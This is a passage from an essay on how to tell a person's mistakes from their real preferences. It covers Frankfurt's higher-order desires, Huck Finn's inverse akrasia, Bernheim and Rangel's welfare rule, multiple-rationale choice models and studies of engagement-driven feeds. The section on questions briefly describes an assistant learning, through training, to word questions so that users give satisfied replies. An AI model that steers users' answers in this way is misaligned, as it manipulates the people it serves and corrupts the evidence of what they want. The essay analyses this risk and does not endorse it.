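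In *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2008), the economists Bernheim and Rangel describe a dispute over which choice to trust when a person chooses one thing in advance and another at the time. Some people trust the earlier choice, because it is made at a distance from the experience and doesn't set off the processes that undermine self-control. Others trust the later choice, because people appreciate a reward properly only in the moment and think about it too abstractly beforehand. Bernheim and Rangel conclude that patterns of choice cannot settle the dispute.

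Other evidence may favour one side in a particular case. On some evenings the woman may misjudge how tired she will be, as Read and van Leeuwen's participants seem to have misjudged their hunger. On others she may know exactly how she will feel because she has slept badly all week.

In Laibson's model, the evening self has the same present bias as the morning one, so planning a run the night before does not show that the evening self is more patient. The woman who plans her run at nine may still be watching television at midnight, even though at nine she wanted to be asleep by then. If the evening self is a better judge of whether to get up, the reason must be that it has no immediate stake in staying warm at six. One side of the dispute would call that impartiality, while the other could answer that it is easy to be strict about a discomfort one does not yet feel.

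### Desires about desires

Another criterion is which of her desires the woman wants to act on. Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) distinguishes desires to do something (first-order) from desires to have or not to have certain desires (second-order). Frankfurt was writing about free will and what makes a creature a person, not about error, but his distinction seems to offer a way to tell which side of a conflict a person is on.

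Only some second-order desires would serve as a standard for calling an act a mistake. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who wants to crave a drug so that he can understand the addicts he treats, but does not want to take it. A second-order volition is stronger because it is a wish to be moved to act by a particular desire.

Frankfurt describes three addicts with the same physical condition, all of whom inevitably take the drug. The unwilling addict wants both to take it and to refrain, and he wants the desire to refrain to win. When it loses, he can meaningfully say that a force other than his own moved him. The addict Frankfurt calls a wanton may have the same two desires but does not care which wins. The willing addict is delighted with his addiction and would try to renew the craving if it began to fade.

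If we judge mistakes by second-order volitions, only the unwilling addict makes one when he takes the drug. In the alarm example, we would also distinguish a woman who hates her lie-ins from one who is content with them, even if they got up equally often. Many people side with the planning subagent, perhaps because they picture the woman as being like the unwilling addict.

But second-order desires can conflict too. The woman may wish that her desire to run were stronger, and also wish that she were less driven and could enjoy a lie-in without guilt. Frankfurt thinks that someone who hasn't resolved such a conflict is in danger of having no second-order volition, and that a severe conflict can paralyse the will. An observer therefore can't use his distinction to identify the mistake in the cases where the observer most needs help.

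One could appeal to a third-order desire about which second-order desire should win, and then to a fourth. Frankfurt accepts that the series has no theoretical limit but argues that it can stop without being arbitrary. If a man wants without reservation to be moved by his desire to concentrate on his work, this commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders, and no further question arises. Gary Watson objected in 1975 that stopping there is arbitrary if a "decisive commitment" just means refusing to go any higher. Peeters quotes the objection in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction* and reports that Frankfurt later admitted his notion of decisive commitment was "terribly obscure".

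Frankfurt's answer is plausible for the man who wants to concentrate, because he has no reservations, but for the same reason nobody needs a criterion to decide what he wants. The woman does have reservations, so calling one of her desires decisive would assume the conclusion.

It is also unclear why a higher desire should have more authority than a lower one. Frankfurt notes that a person may form second-order volitions capriciously and irresponsibly, and that these volitions are evaluations only in the sense that they are preferences. In a model with subagents, the woman's wish that her desire to run should win may just be the planning subagent's preference for running, described at a higher level. The resting subagent has an equally good reason to favour the opposite wish.

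In *Free Agency* (1975), Watson proposes distinguishing what people want from what they value. On his account, an action is unfree when the person's own motivation prevents her from getting what she most values. This dispenses with the ladder of desires and seems right about an addict who sees nothing good in the drug. It helps less with the alarm if the woman values both her fitness and rest, since somebody would still have to say which she values more.

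### When the considered judgement is the worse one

All these criteria tend to favour a person's reflective side, but that side can be wrong, as it is in Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*. Huck is helping Jim escape from slavery. He believes this is wicked and decides to give Jim up. But when he meets men looking for runaways, he makes them believe that the man on his raft is his father, who has smallpox, and they keep away.

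The philosophers Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder call Huck's case inverse akrasia, because he does the right thing while believing that it is wrong. In her book *Unprincipled Virtue*, Arpaly also claims that sometimes "an agent is more rational for acting against her better judgment". *Rational Akrasia* (2009), a blog post that quotes and endorses her argument, explains that this happens when the judgement is completely irrational, because following it would be seriously irrational, while failing to follow it is only a minor fault.

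For a less dramatic case, suppose the woman with the alarm has resolved to run every day and has dismissed a week of shin pain as an excuse. At six she stays in bed because her leg hurts. On reflection, she considers this a mistake, but her reluctance is a response to pain that she left out of that judgement. An assistant that always favoured her evening plan would help her injure herself.

By the standard of structural rationality, Huck is irrational whether or not his judgement is good. This is compatible with Arpaly's point, because Huck could become consistent either by handing Jim over or by giving up the belief that he ought to. Others doubt that Huck acts for a moral reason. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett, for instance, saw the case as a conflict between ethics and sympathy. Huck's reason for acting affects how much credit he deserves, but on either reading his considered judgement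 is a worse guide than the motive he acts on.

A defender of reflection could reply that Huck has not reflected enough, and that he would reject slavery if he understood it better. This is plausible, but the standard is then the judgement of an improved Huck whom somebody has to imagine, which raises the same problems as the dispute over the inner rational agent.

Huck's case also counts against complete relativism. Readers who think he was right are relying on a moral standard that comes from neither side of him, rather than simply backing whichever side won. By that standard, handing Jim over would have been wrong even if every part of Huck had favoured it. No equally clear moral standard settles whether the woman should run or sleep.

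Jeff Sebo argues in *Multiplicity, Self-Narrative, and Akrasia* (2014) that a person can hold two best judgements at the same time, one more comprehensive than the other, and can rationally act on the less comprehensive one. The act is akratic because it goes against the more comprehensive judgement. At six o'clock, the woman might judge that sleep is best for how she feels now and that running is best for her life as a whole.

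This is an attractive description of being in two minds, and it suggests comprehensiveness as a criterion. That would work best where the wider judgement includes every consideration in the narrower one. But when the woman makes her plan in the evening, she may consider her health and the race she has entered but not how tired she will be, while at six she may consider her tiredness but not her health or the race. Neither judgement then includes everything in the other. Huck's judgement that he should give Jim up was also based on a good deal, including what he had learned from nearly everyone around him.

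### Choices that nothing contradicts

Bernheim and Rangel try to avoid choosing which subagent should prevail. They treat a person's choices as guidance, whatever goal or process lies behind them, but only where those choices are consistent with one another.

In their notation, a choice situation is a pair (X, d). X is the set of options, and d is a condition that may affect the choice but that somebody choosing on the person's behalf would ignore, such as the time of choosing, which option is the default, or an arbitrary number that she has just seen. C(X, d) is the set of options she is willing to choose in that situation. Their rule is

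x P* y if, whenever x and y are both in X, y is not in C(X, d).

An option x is better for a person than y if she never chooses y when x is available. Bernheim and Rangel prove that this relation never forms a cycle, however odd her choices are, provided that they are recorded for every finite set of options. They also prove that it makes more distinctions than any other rule that never overrules one of her choices.

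The woman chooses running over sleeping in the evening and sleeping over running at six. These choices conflict, so the rule does not rank the two options. If each subagent picks its favourite when it is in control, the rule ranks sleeping above the phone, because neither would take the phone when sleep was available. It does not rank running above the phone, because the resting subagent prefers the phone to running. These results match the rankings that both subagents share. Bernheim and Rangel prove that this match holds whenever each condition activates one consistent ranking and every condition can occur with every set of options.

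For a person with present bias, the rule is very cautious. Bernheim and Rangel assume that she foresees her later choices and consider every possible series of steps by which she might arrive at a plan. One plan then beats another only if it still looks better when she multiplies its benefits by β again for each further period of delay. To apply this to the alarm, count sleep as worth 5 at six and the run as worth 7 later in the day. Seen from the evening, running beats sleeping only if

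β² × 7 > β × 5,

which means that β must be above 5/7. But with a β that high, the woman would have got up anyway.

Longer delays make the requirement extreme. If β is 0.95 and each period is a day, a reward that comes 30 days after a sacrifice must be about 4.7 times as large as the sacrifice for the rule to favour the sacrifice. One that comes a year later must be more than 100 million times as large. Bernheim and Rangel acknowledge that the rule may be informative about short-term procrastination but not about saving for retirement.

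### Excluding a choice as suspect

To judge which choice about the alarm was a mistake, one has to discount either the one made in the evening or the one made at six. Bernheim and Rangel would discount a choice if there is evidence that the person misunderstood her options, perhaps because she overlooked something, forgot it or wrongly predicted the consequences. Suppose a man chooses one option when he hears both described, and the other when part of the description is in writing. If the room was too dark to read in, the choice he made by listening is the better guide.

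They then define a mistake as a choice made in a suspect situation and contradicted by choices in situations that are not suspect. American visitors to Britain are sometimes hurt because they look only to the left before stepping into the road, although they know traffic comes from the right. On this definition, the visitor's error is in how he understands his options, and his choice may be sensible given that understanding.

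The definition gives a different account of Frankfurt's addicts. In earlier work, Bernheim and Rangel argued from neuroscience that repeated use of an addictive drug disrupts how the brain forecasts rewards when the addict meets cues associated with the drug. Choices made among those cues are therefore suspect, and arrangements the addict makes in advance are a better guide. This supports the unwilling addict's wish to refrain without appealing to higher-order desires. The willing addict's choices among the cues would be just as suspect, but if he also arranged in advance to keep the drug within reach, the rule would give no reason to call his taking it a mistake.

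For the woman, the answer depends on the evidence about each choice. If she is too drowsy at six to remember that she has a race on Saturday, the choice at six is suspect and her evening choice to run prevails. If she cannot imagine in the evening how tired she will be, the evening choice is suspect and her choice to sleep prevails. If she is clear-headed and well informed at both times, Bernheim and Rangel have no grounds for excluding either choice, and they accept that the answer is ambiguous. When nearly all of a person's choices are suspect, as with severe dementia, they would substitute the choices of similar people whose decisions are sound.

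Bernheim and Rangel reject the seemingly fairer option of letting her decide which of her choices should count. She would have to decide before six, when she is at a distance from the experience, but she is supposed to be settling whether choices made at a distance can be trusted. Having her make another choice about whether to trust that decision would raise the same problem, and there is no logical place to stop. Frankfurt's higher-order desires led to a similar regress.

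Bernheim and Rangel do offer one argument for the long-run view. They consider only decisions that a person makes all at once, with full commitment, and ignore plans that she carries out in stages. They prove that the best plan for spending a given sum over time is then the one that looks best at the first moment. This is because nobody can choose what she has already consumed, so her choices don't reveal how her later selves regard the past, and a plan has to be acceptable whatever their attitudes are. Once a later moment arrives, other plans for the remaining time also count as best. If this argument supports the woman's evening self, it does so because that self chooses first, which is a weak reason to think that it is right.

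### Mistakes on both sides' terms

In the third row of the table, lying awake with the phone is a mistake whichever subagent prevails, because it is worse than sleeping for both the planning subagent and the resting subagent. It is also a mistake by any weighted total of the two standards, whatever the weights or units.

The conflict itself may explain why she reaches for her phone, since she feels too guilty to sleep and too comfortable to get up. Her case fits Frankfurt's remark about a paralysed will. An assistant could suggest leaving the phone in the kitchen without taking a view on whether she should run.

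The same reasoning applies to some combinations of acts. When Wentworth's committee vetoed both the Tuesday runs and the Sunday lie-ins, the two refusals together were a mistake for every member, although neither was on its own.

Whether an act is a mistake for every subagent depends on which subagents the model includes. A critic could add a third that enjoys the phone, and her phone use would no longer be a mistake for all of them. But if anyone may add a subagent to suit each act, no act is ever a mistake for all of them, and the model explains nothing. The critic needs independent evidence for the third subagent, for example that she happily spends free afternoons on her phone when she is neither tired nor avoiding anything.

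Bernheim and Rangel's rule cannot identify this mistake once she starts making it. If she picks up the phone on some mornings when she could have slept, and nobody has a reason to exclude those mornings, then the phone is no longer an option she never chooses over sleep. Bernheim and Rangel also mention an approach by Green and Hojman, who treat apparently irrational choices as compromises between conflicting preferences held at the same time, and judge a person's welfare by what those preferences have in common. This approach could count the phone as a mistake, but it requires knowing the preferences behind the choices.

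### Conflicts that give way to the truth

Some subagents would stop disagreeing if they had the facts. If the woman's notes from earlier runs persuade her that she will enjoy this one, the value the resting subagent places on running may rise from −0.8 to above zero, and running is then best for both subagents. Her earlier lie-ins were then mistakes even by the resting subagent's aim of sparing her an unpleasant morning.

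Information can also change the planning subagent's values. If a trainer shows the woman that sleeping only five hours is undoing the benefit of her runs, that subagent's 2 may fall below zero, and sleeping will be best for both subagents. In either case, an observer can call the old behaviour a mistake without favouring one subagent in advance, because the facts determine which subagent's values change.

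The test has to use information that is true and reasonably complete. Photographs of happy runners might also get her out of bed, and a list of running injuries might keep her in it. Both could be accurate and still mislead her by what they leave out.

### Settling the matter between them

People who disagree about what is best can still agree on an arrangement, and the same may be true of subagents. Suppose the woman's conflict leaves her lying awake with her phone every morning. If the values in the table add up from day to day, a week of this stalemate is worth −7 to the planning subagent and −3.5 to the resting subagent. A week with four runs and three lie-ins would be worth 8 and −3.2, so both would do better than in the stalemate. Replacing one of the lie-ins with a fifth run would reduce the resting subagent's total to −4, which is worse than the stalemate.

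If the woman decides to run on four fixed days, and accepts the arrangement both in the evening and at six in the morning, she has a standard that belongs to neither subagent. Staying in bed on a running day is a mistake by that standard, even though the resting subagent gains from it that morning, and so is getting up to run on a rest day. She can think at six, without contradiction, that the arrangement is fair and that she is about to break it.

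However, an arrangement can last without being acceptable to anyone. Eric, the man in Sotala's example whose protectors left him exhausted and depressed, was in a fairly stable condition. To settle the conflict, an arrangement has to be one the person would accept at the times when each side is strong. If the woman rejects hers every morning, she has made another evening plan without settling anything.

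### How much of the claim is true

The unqualified claim that a mistake depends on which subagent prevails is false. If "prevails" means controlling the act, the word "mistake" becomes nearly useless, and the phone example shows that an act can be wrong for every subagent involved. If "prevails" means controlling what the person later says, the claim is true of her reports, but changing her report at nine o'clock does not change what was good for her at six.

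The claim holds for a narrower class of conflicts, in which the subagents want different things, would still want them if they knew the relevant facts, and have no arrangement that the person accepts at both times. Anyone who calls the lie-in a mistake is then using the planning subagent's standard, just as anyone who calls the run a mistake is using the resting subagent's. Both regrets are real, and a model could include both. To treat one of them as an error, the modeller needs a reason to prefer one standard. A theory of well-being might provide a good reason, and so might ethics, as it does for Huck, but the woman's behaviour cannot, and neither can the fact that one subagent won.

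## Inferring several goals from one person's behaviour

No single goal fits the woman's behaviour well, so a program could try to infer two, one for running and one for sleep, along with a rule for which goal controls each act. Then neither setting the alarm nor switching it off would have to count as a mistake. This is the natural fix for a program that began with one goal and a list of errors. But every added goal also makes it easier to fit whatever a person does, and economists have worked out by how much.

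### Two rankings for one menu

In 1957 Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa described a diner who orders chicken when the menu offers only steak and chicken, but steak when it also offers frog's legs. No single ranking of the three dishes produces both choices, because someone who ranks steak first would also choose it when the only alternative is chicken.

*Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales* (Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler, 2002) uses several preference rankings to explain choices that no single ranking can. A diner who orders steak when frog's legs are on the menu, and chicken when they are not, needs two rankings, one with steak first and one with chicken first. The switch could be sensible, since frog's legs may be a sign of a good kitchen.

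More generally, suppose a person chooses one option, c(A), from every possible menu A that can be made up from N options. A set of rankings explains her choices if, for every menu, c(A) is the highest option in A on at least one of the rankings. Any ranking may apply to any menu. With this much freedom, N − 1 rankings can explain any choices at all:

1. Take an option b that she does not choose from the full menu.
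2. For each other option a, write a ranking that puts a first and b second. This makes N − 1 rankings.
3. Whenever she chooses an option a other than b, the ranking with a first explains the choice.
4. Whenever she chooses b, the menu is not the full one, so it lacks some option x. The ranking with x first and b second then explains the choice, because b is the highest option available.

A diner choosing from every possible menu of three dishes could show 24 different patterns of choice. A single ranking of the dishes accounts for 6 of these patterns, and two rankings can account for all 24, so the fact that two rankings fit the diner's choices is no evidence that he has two ways of choosing. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the explanation appeals to us partly because it is so easy to describe when each ranking applies.

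They also prove that as N grows, the share of choice patterns that fewer than N − 1 rankings can explain shrinks to zero. For 20 options, their formula puts this share below 0.2%. But this result counts every possible pattern equally, and most of them look like random picks. It would be remarkable if just two rankings explained somebody's choices from every menu that can be drawn from 20 options. A program that may use 19 rankings can explain any set of choices, so its success is not evidence about the person's goals.

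The problem is worse in practice because real records are incomplete. Twenty options allow more than a million menus, and nobody has chosen from all of them. The fewer menus a record covers, the fewer rankings a program needs to fit the choices.

### Why the smallest number can mislead

A program could treat the smallest number of rankings that fits a person's choices as their number of goals, but some people with one simple habit would then seem to have many goals. Suppose a guest at a tea party always takes the second-largest slice of cake to avoid looking greedy. Kalai and colleagues show that explaining this habit for a cake cut into N slices takes log₂N rankings, rounded up, which means four rankings for 16 slices. Explaining the choices of a voter who always picks the middle candidate on a scale from left to right takes more than 40 rankings when there are 100 possible candidates.

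A person with two aims can also behave as if she had only one. For example, a woman might choose the healthiest breakfast on offer if it is healthy enough, and otherwise the tastiest. All her choices fit a single ranking, which lists the sufficiently healthy breakfasts in order of health, followed by the rest in order of taste.

In each case we understand the choices because we know something besides the choices themselves. The guest doesn't want to seem greedy, and once the program describes each slice by how greedy taking it would look as well as by its size, a single goal explains the guest's choices. Kalai and colleagues accept that when the description omits such a motive, we should correct it, even if a few rankings already fit the choices. They offer their method mainly for cases where we know only the choices.

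A rival method keeps the one ranking that fits the most choices and counts the remaining choices as errors. If 92 of a man's 100 lunches fit one ranking of the canteen's dishes, this method finds one goal and eight mistakes, while the method of multiple rankings might find two goals and no mistakes. Both descriptions fit the record of lunches, so the learner cannot determine from that record alone which is right.

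### A known rule for combining goals

In Kalai and colleagues' framework, a single ranking determines each choice. Subagents might instead make each decision together, perhaps by adding up their utilities or by bargaining. Knowing which rule they use might narrow the set of goals a program could infer from the person's behaviour.

Ambrus and Rozen (2015), in *Rationalising Choice with Multi-self Models*, show that even a fully specified theory of how a person's selves combine their preferences typically has no testable implications unless it also limits the number of selves. They measure irrationality by counting violations of the principle that a person who chooses an option from a menu should still choose it when other options are removed. The number of violations that a combination rule is guaranteed to explain grows linearly with the number of selves. An earlier working paper, *Rationalizing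 Choice with Multi-Self Models* (2008), showed that many rules generally need at most five selves for each violation. A person with four violations might therefore need 20 selves, which is hardly a simpler description of her than a list of her choices.

Armstrong and Mindermann's learner could fit any goal to any behaviour because it did not assume a fixed planning rule. A learner that infers several goals has the same freedom if it can choose how many goals there are, even when the rule for combining them is fixed. Economic models of self-control avoid this problem by tightly restricting how a person's selves can differ, so their predictions, such as when somebody will write a report, can turn out to be wrong.

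### Evidence about how many selves there are

Ambrus and Rozen conclude that researchers need reliable information about the number of selves. Researchers can count the members of a household or a committee, but nobody can count the selves of the woman with the alarm in the same way. Several kinds of evidence would help to estimate their number.

One way to test whether a person has several goals is to find a condition that predicts which goal will prevail. If she follows one ranking of her options when she is hungry and another when she has eaten, a researcher can measure her hunger before she chooses and predict which ranking she will follow. The claim that she has these two rankings fails if she follows the "hungry" ranking after a large meal. Without such a condition, a program can assign each choice to whichever ranking fits after seeing it.

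Inferred goals can also be tested on new choices. A program could infer two goals from half of her meals and predict the rest, then repeat this with three goals. The third goal probably won't improve the predictions if it only fits a few odd lunches, but it should if it reflects a lasting motive. This test can limit the number of goals a program has reason to use, but a habit or a recurring error can improve predictions just as much as a goal.

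Researchers can also build the structure of the conflict into the model. In *Reason-based choice*, de Clippel and Eliaz treat a choice as a bargain between a person's selves. They use this to explain why people tend to pick a middling option, and why an option becomes more popular when a clearly worse version of it is added to the menu. The model is informative because it starts from known patterns of choice and explains them, instead of adding a self for each exception.

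### Learning the goals of players in a game

If subagents respond to one another, working out what each of them wants resembles a problem called inverse game theory. Game theory normally starts with what the players want and works out what they will do. *Inverse game theory* goes in the other direction. In the version set out in *Inverse Learning in 2×2 Games* (2026), player i's utility from a combination of actions a is

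uᵢ(a) = φᵢ(a) · wᵢ

where φᵢ(a) is a known list of features of the outcome and wᵢ is the list of weights that the player gives them. The learner observes what all the players do and looks for weights that would make their actions an equilibrium. In the best-known kind, a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only their own action.

Econometricians use this to infer what bidders in online auctions are willing to pay, according to *Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning* (2025). An auction record shows who bid what, but when the woman stays in bed, an observer sees only one act, not what each subagent contributed to it. Laibson's model comes closest to an ordinary game, because each self acts at a known time. In Wentworth's committee, where any member can veto a change, an observer cannot see the votes.

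A game can also have several equilibria, some better for the players than others. *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes this as the first fundamental difference from single-agent IRL, where all optimal policies are equally good for the agent. The woman's mornings awake with her phone are worse for both subagents than a week of four runs and three lie-ins, but either arrangement might last if neither subagent can gain by changing its behaviour alone. A program that treated the stalemate as one agent's best choice would infer that she likes lying awake with her phone.

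The alarm example resembles a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to an action and a follower responds. The evening self sets the alarm, and the morning self decides what to do about it. In *Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games*, Wu, Fang and colleagues (2022) note that earlier work found it very hard to learn a follower's utility if the follower is perfectly rational. They prove that learning becomes more efficient when the follower is imperfectly rational in a smooth way. A perfectly rational follower's choices show only which option is best, but how often an imperfect follower picks the second-best option also shows how close the two are. As with Chan and colleagues' simulated drivers, the learner has to know what kind of imperfection the follower has.

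The learner can also intervene. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (2025) shows that an outsider can learn players' utilities by sending them signals and paying them according to their actions. The method does not assume that the players are in equilibrium, only that they learn from experience well enough that, in the long run, they do not regret having passed up any fixed action. Someone could pay the woman five pounds for getting up at six, but could not be sure which subagent had received the money. If the planning subagent counts the payment as another reason for a plan it already favoured, her response does not measure the resting subagent's reluctance alone.

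Real players are rarely in exact equilibrium. Feik, Pinson and Paccagnan (2026), in *Suboptimality Loss for Inverse Learning from Imperfect Equilibria*, report that one family of existing methods is highly sensitive to noisy or inconsistent observations. Their alternative finds the utilities that minimise the total amount the players could have gained by each changing their own action, which is in effect their total regret. In a simulated market of competing firms, it stayed accurate where the older methods gave useless estimates. Adding up regret makes sense for firms that count their profits in money, but not for subagents without a shared unit.

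### Questions that bring out one side

An assistant could try to avoid these problems by asking people what they want. But if several subagents influence an answer, the wording of the question can change how much influence each of them has. If an assistant asks the woman at bedtime whether it should help her stick to her training plan, the question brings her fitness to mind, and she may honestly say yes. She may also honestly say yes if it asks whether she would like to be left in peace tomorrow, because that question brings her tiredness to mind.

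An assistant could learn to steer her answers in this way without anybody intending it, because ordinary training could favour wordings that get a satisfied reply. An assistant that instead relies only on her behaviour sees just the outcomes of her inner conflicts, so it will have almost no evidence of a subagent that nearly always loses.

Questions may also favour the part of a person that explains her conduct to others. If that part focuses particularly on social rules, a program that learns from her considered answers could learn mostly what she thinks she ought to want. Asking the same thing in several randomly chosen ways would show how much the wording matters. If her answers change, the program has learned that she is in conflict, but not which wording to rely on.

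### A user who cannot stop scrolling

Online platforms have faced a version of this problem for years, because they learn what to show people mainly from what people click on and watch. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare such a platform to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of crisps. The host may refill it out of kindness, although the guest was hoping somebody would take it away.

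In their model, a user has an impulsive system 1 and a forward-looking system 2, and looks at one item after another. Four numbers describe what happens:

- v̄ is the average value of an item to system 2 while it is still interested.
- W is what system 2 could gain in the same time by doing something else.
- q is the probability, after each item, that system 2 is still interested.
- p is the probability that an item hooks system 1, in which case the user goes on to the next item without deciding to. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

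System 2 remains interested for an average of 1/(1 − q) items. After that it wants to leave, but it has to wait until an item fails to hook system 1, which takes another p/(1 − p) items on average. The expected number of items viewed, which is the platform's measure of engagement, is therefore

T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

and the expected benefit to system 2 is

S = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

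If S would be negative, system 2 foresees this and the user stays away, so both S and T are zero. The table compares five streams of content, with W set to 1.

| Content | p | q | v̄ | Items viewed (T) | Benefit (S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 0.5 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Interesting for longer | 0 | 0.8 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| Drawn out | 0 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Moreish | 0.75 | 0.5 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
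| Very moreish | 0.85 | 0.5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The three streams in the middle produce the same engagement, but their benefit ranges from 1 to 10. Even a platform that wanted to help its users could not tell these streams apart if it observed only how long users stayed. If it kept making the content more moreish, engagement would rise until p reached 0.8 and the benefit reached zero. Beyond that point, users would suddenly quit.

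Drawn-out content can cause a mismatch between engagement and benefit to users, even when users have no inner conflict. Someone who needs one short video on how to mend a tap may have to watch ten. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that in their model, whenever the most engaging content is worse for users than other content, it must either be more moreish, or both hold users' interest for longer and have lower value.

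More moreish content can be better for users, since what appeals to system 1 may also please system 2. If v̄ = 3 + 2p and q is still 0.5, the benefit rises from 4 to a peak of 5 at p = 0.5, then falls. Engagement keeps growing until p is about 0.88, where users view between nine and ten items and gain nothing.

### What a platform could find out

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest several ways to tell these cases apart. A platform could ask users how much they had wanted to watch. If they wanted two items and watched five, the three extra items imply that p/(1 − p) = 3, so p is 0.75. The platform could also ask users after each session how satisfied they were. If p is greater than q, satisfaction eventually falls as sessions get longer, because system 1 was the main reason users stayed for the longest sessions. If q is greater than p, satisfaction eventually rises with length.

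A platform can gather some evidence without asking users questions. If a change to the feed makes sessions longer but fewer people open the app, the new content is probably moreish. The platform can also insert a pause, which gives users held by system 1 a chance to leave, while those who are still interested will carry on. Similarly, if automatic play increases viewing of celebrity gossip much more than viewing of science videos, the gossip is probably the more moreish of the two.

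These inferences depend on the designer being right about what a pause or automatic play does to the user, which Kleinberg and colleagues say the data alone cannot establish. They depend even more on the assumption that system 2's preferences are the person's "actual" ones. The model shows clearly what follows from this assumption but provides no evidence for it, and Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that one might say a person has two inconsistent sets of preferences. In the model, an item's value to system 1 affects only whether the user keeps scrolling and is left out of the benefit. Suppose that each of the three extra items in the moreish stream gave the user a pleasure worth 2, and that the modeller counted it. The extra items would then add 3 to the benefit instead of subtracting 3.

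### What Twitter's users said they wanted

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared two Twitter (now X) feeds. One ranked tweets by predicted engagement, such as replies or time spent looking. The other showed the latest tweets from accounts the user followed. In February 2023, the researchers collected the first ten tweets that each feed would have shown to each of 806 American users. A browser extension hid the tweets during collection. The participants then saw them in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one on Twitter. The researchers used these answers as their standard for what users prefer.

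By that standard, the engagement ranking did slightly better overall, with users rating its tweets 0.06 standard deviations higher. But they rated the political tweets it selected 0.18 standard deviations lower. It also selected tweets that expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility to the reader's political opponents or allies (by 0.24). Earlier experiments inside Twitter had found that people spent more time on the platform with the engagement ranking, so time spent and stated preference seem to conflict mainly over political tweets.

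Milli and colleagues then re-ranked each person's roughly twenty tweets by that person's own answers. The top ten were less angry and less partisan than those the algorithm had chosen. Most of the difference came from removing tweets by the other side and tweets hostile to the reader's own side, while hostility towards the reader's opponents stayed about the same. People still seemed to want their opponents attacked when they gave their opinions deliberately, which makes it harder to treat partisan feeling as an impulse they would reject if they were calmer.

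The new ranking had very few tweets to choose from, and the algorithm had picked about half of them. Readers might welcome polite tweets from opponents if a larger pool contained some. Participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. People who rate twenty tweets in a row for a survey may not reflect deeply, so their answers may not show what they would think after consideration.

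### The cost of temptation in minutes

In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) instead used as their standard the amount of time people would choose for themselves in advance. In 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults through advertisements that did not mention phone use, and recorded their screen time with an app. The study covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

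The researchers offered a randomly chosen group $2.50 for every hour by which they reduced their use over three weeks. This group cut their use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. They still used the apps 19 minutes a day less in the three weeks after the payments ended, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that, which suggests that using social media is partly a habit. In a second random assignment, the researchers let some participants set themselves daily limits, which took effect the next day. Although they weren't paid to, 78% set limits that restricted their use, and the group's average use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%.

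To get from these numbers to an estimate of self-control problems, Allcott and colleagues assume that a person planning ahead values x hours of use at u(x), but when the time comes acts as if the value were

u(x) + γx.

The number γ measures temptation. It works like a discount on each hour of use, so people's response to the payments can be used to express it in dollars. If $2.50 an hour changes use by 56 minutes and removing temptation changes it by 22 minutes, then temptation is worth roughly a dollar an hour, ignoring habits. Habits make the long-run effect larger, because using the apps more today makes people want to use them more tomorrow. When the model includes both temptation and habits, setting γ to zero reduces use by 48 minutes a day, or 31%.

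This estimate is better supported than one based on a single purchase of a commitment device. The gym study by Carrera and her colleagues cast doubt on such purchases as evidence. Allcott and colleagues reply that their own participants kept setting limits for twelve weeks, and that those who used the limits also tended to report self-control problems in other ways. But the surveys guided people through setting limits that matched their stated ideals, so simply offering the limits would probably have had a smaller effect.

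*Digital addiction* (2026), a policy brief by the same researchers, stresses how much people differ. Self-control problems accounted for less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. An app that applied the average to everybody would restrict many people who were doing roughly what they had planned. The brief estimates the loss from overuse at $4.62 per person over three weeks, or about $20.3 billion a year for all American users. This is much less than the total benefit of social media, so people who overuse it wouldn't necessarily be better off without it. The experiment took place before short videos became so widespread, and the participants were not a representative sample.

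The 31% is an error only if the plan made in advance is the right standard. Someone who planned half an hour of scrolling might not have foreseen how dull the evening would be. Participants' later reports give the plan some independent support. Those who received payments said they concentrated better and were less distracted, but changes in their happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety and depression were not statistically significant. The case for trusting the plan is probably stronger for people who lose more than 100 minutes a day, though an average result cannot confirm this.

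Plans and ratings can also conflict over the same minute of use. At six in the morning, the woman is looking at a friend's photographs on her phone, past the limit she set the night before. If asked, she says she would like to see more like them. By Milli and colleagues' standard, the platform has chosen well, but by Allcott and colleagues' standard, she should no longer be looking. Both standards can be right, because the first concerns what to show her and the second how long to show it. A platform could follow both by showing her the photographs first and stopping at the limit.

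A chatbot may not have such an easy solution. If the woman asks at six whether to skip her run, she may rate a soothing answer highly and, by the evening, wish it had been blunt. A reward function fitted to either her immediate or her evening ratings would treat the other set as errors. Pooling the two would probably favour the immediate ratings, which are usually easier to collect.

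## Ways to proceed without a separate model of mistakes

Someone has to decide how much weight to give the woman's wishes at six relative to her wishes in the evening, and whoever specifies an error model makes this decision indirectly. Several proposals do without a separate model of mistakes, or need much less of one. Most of them still require the decision at some other point, and a few reduce how much has to be decided.

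### Writing the assumptions down

The most direct answer to the impossibility proof is for designers to openly state a few normative assumptions that behaviour cannot supply. They use these assumptions to exclude most pairs of goal and planning rule, then use the data to choose among the rest.

One plausible assumption is that people usually get easy decisions right. Suppose a man refuses to give a stranger £1,000, and later loses £1,000 by guessing wrongly whether the millionth digit of pi is even. A program that assumed he chose perfectly would infer that he likes losing money on mathematical questions, whereas one that assumed he had limited computing power would infer that he couldn't work out the digit, and would treat his earlier refusal as better evidence of what he wants. This approach requires an estimate of how hard each decision was, but no list of biases. It does not help with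 the alarm, because choosing between running and sleeping takes no more calculation at six than at nine.

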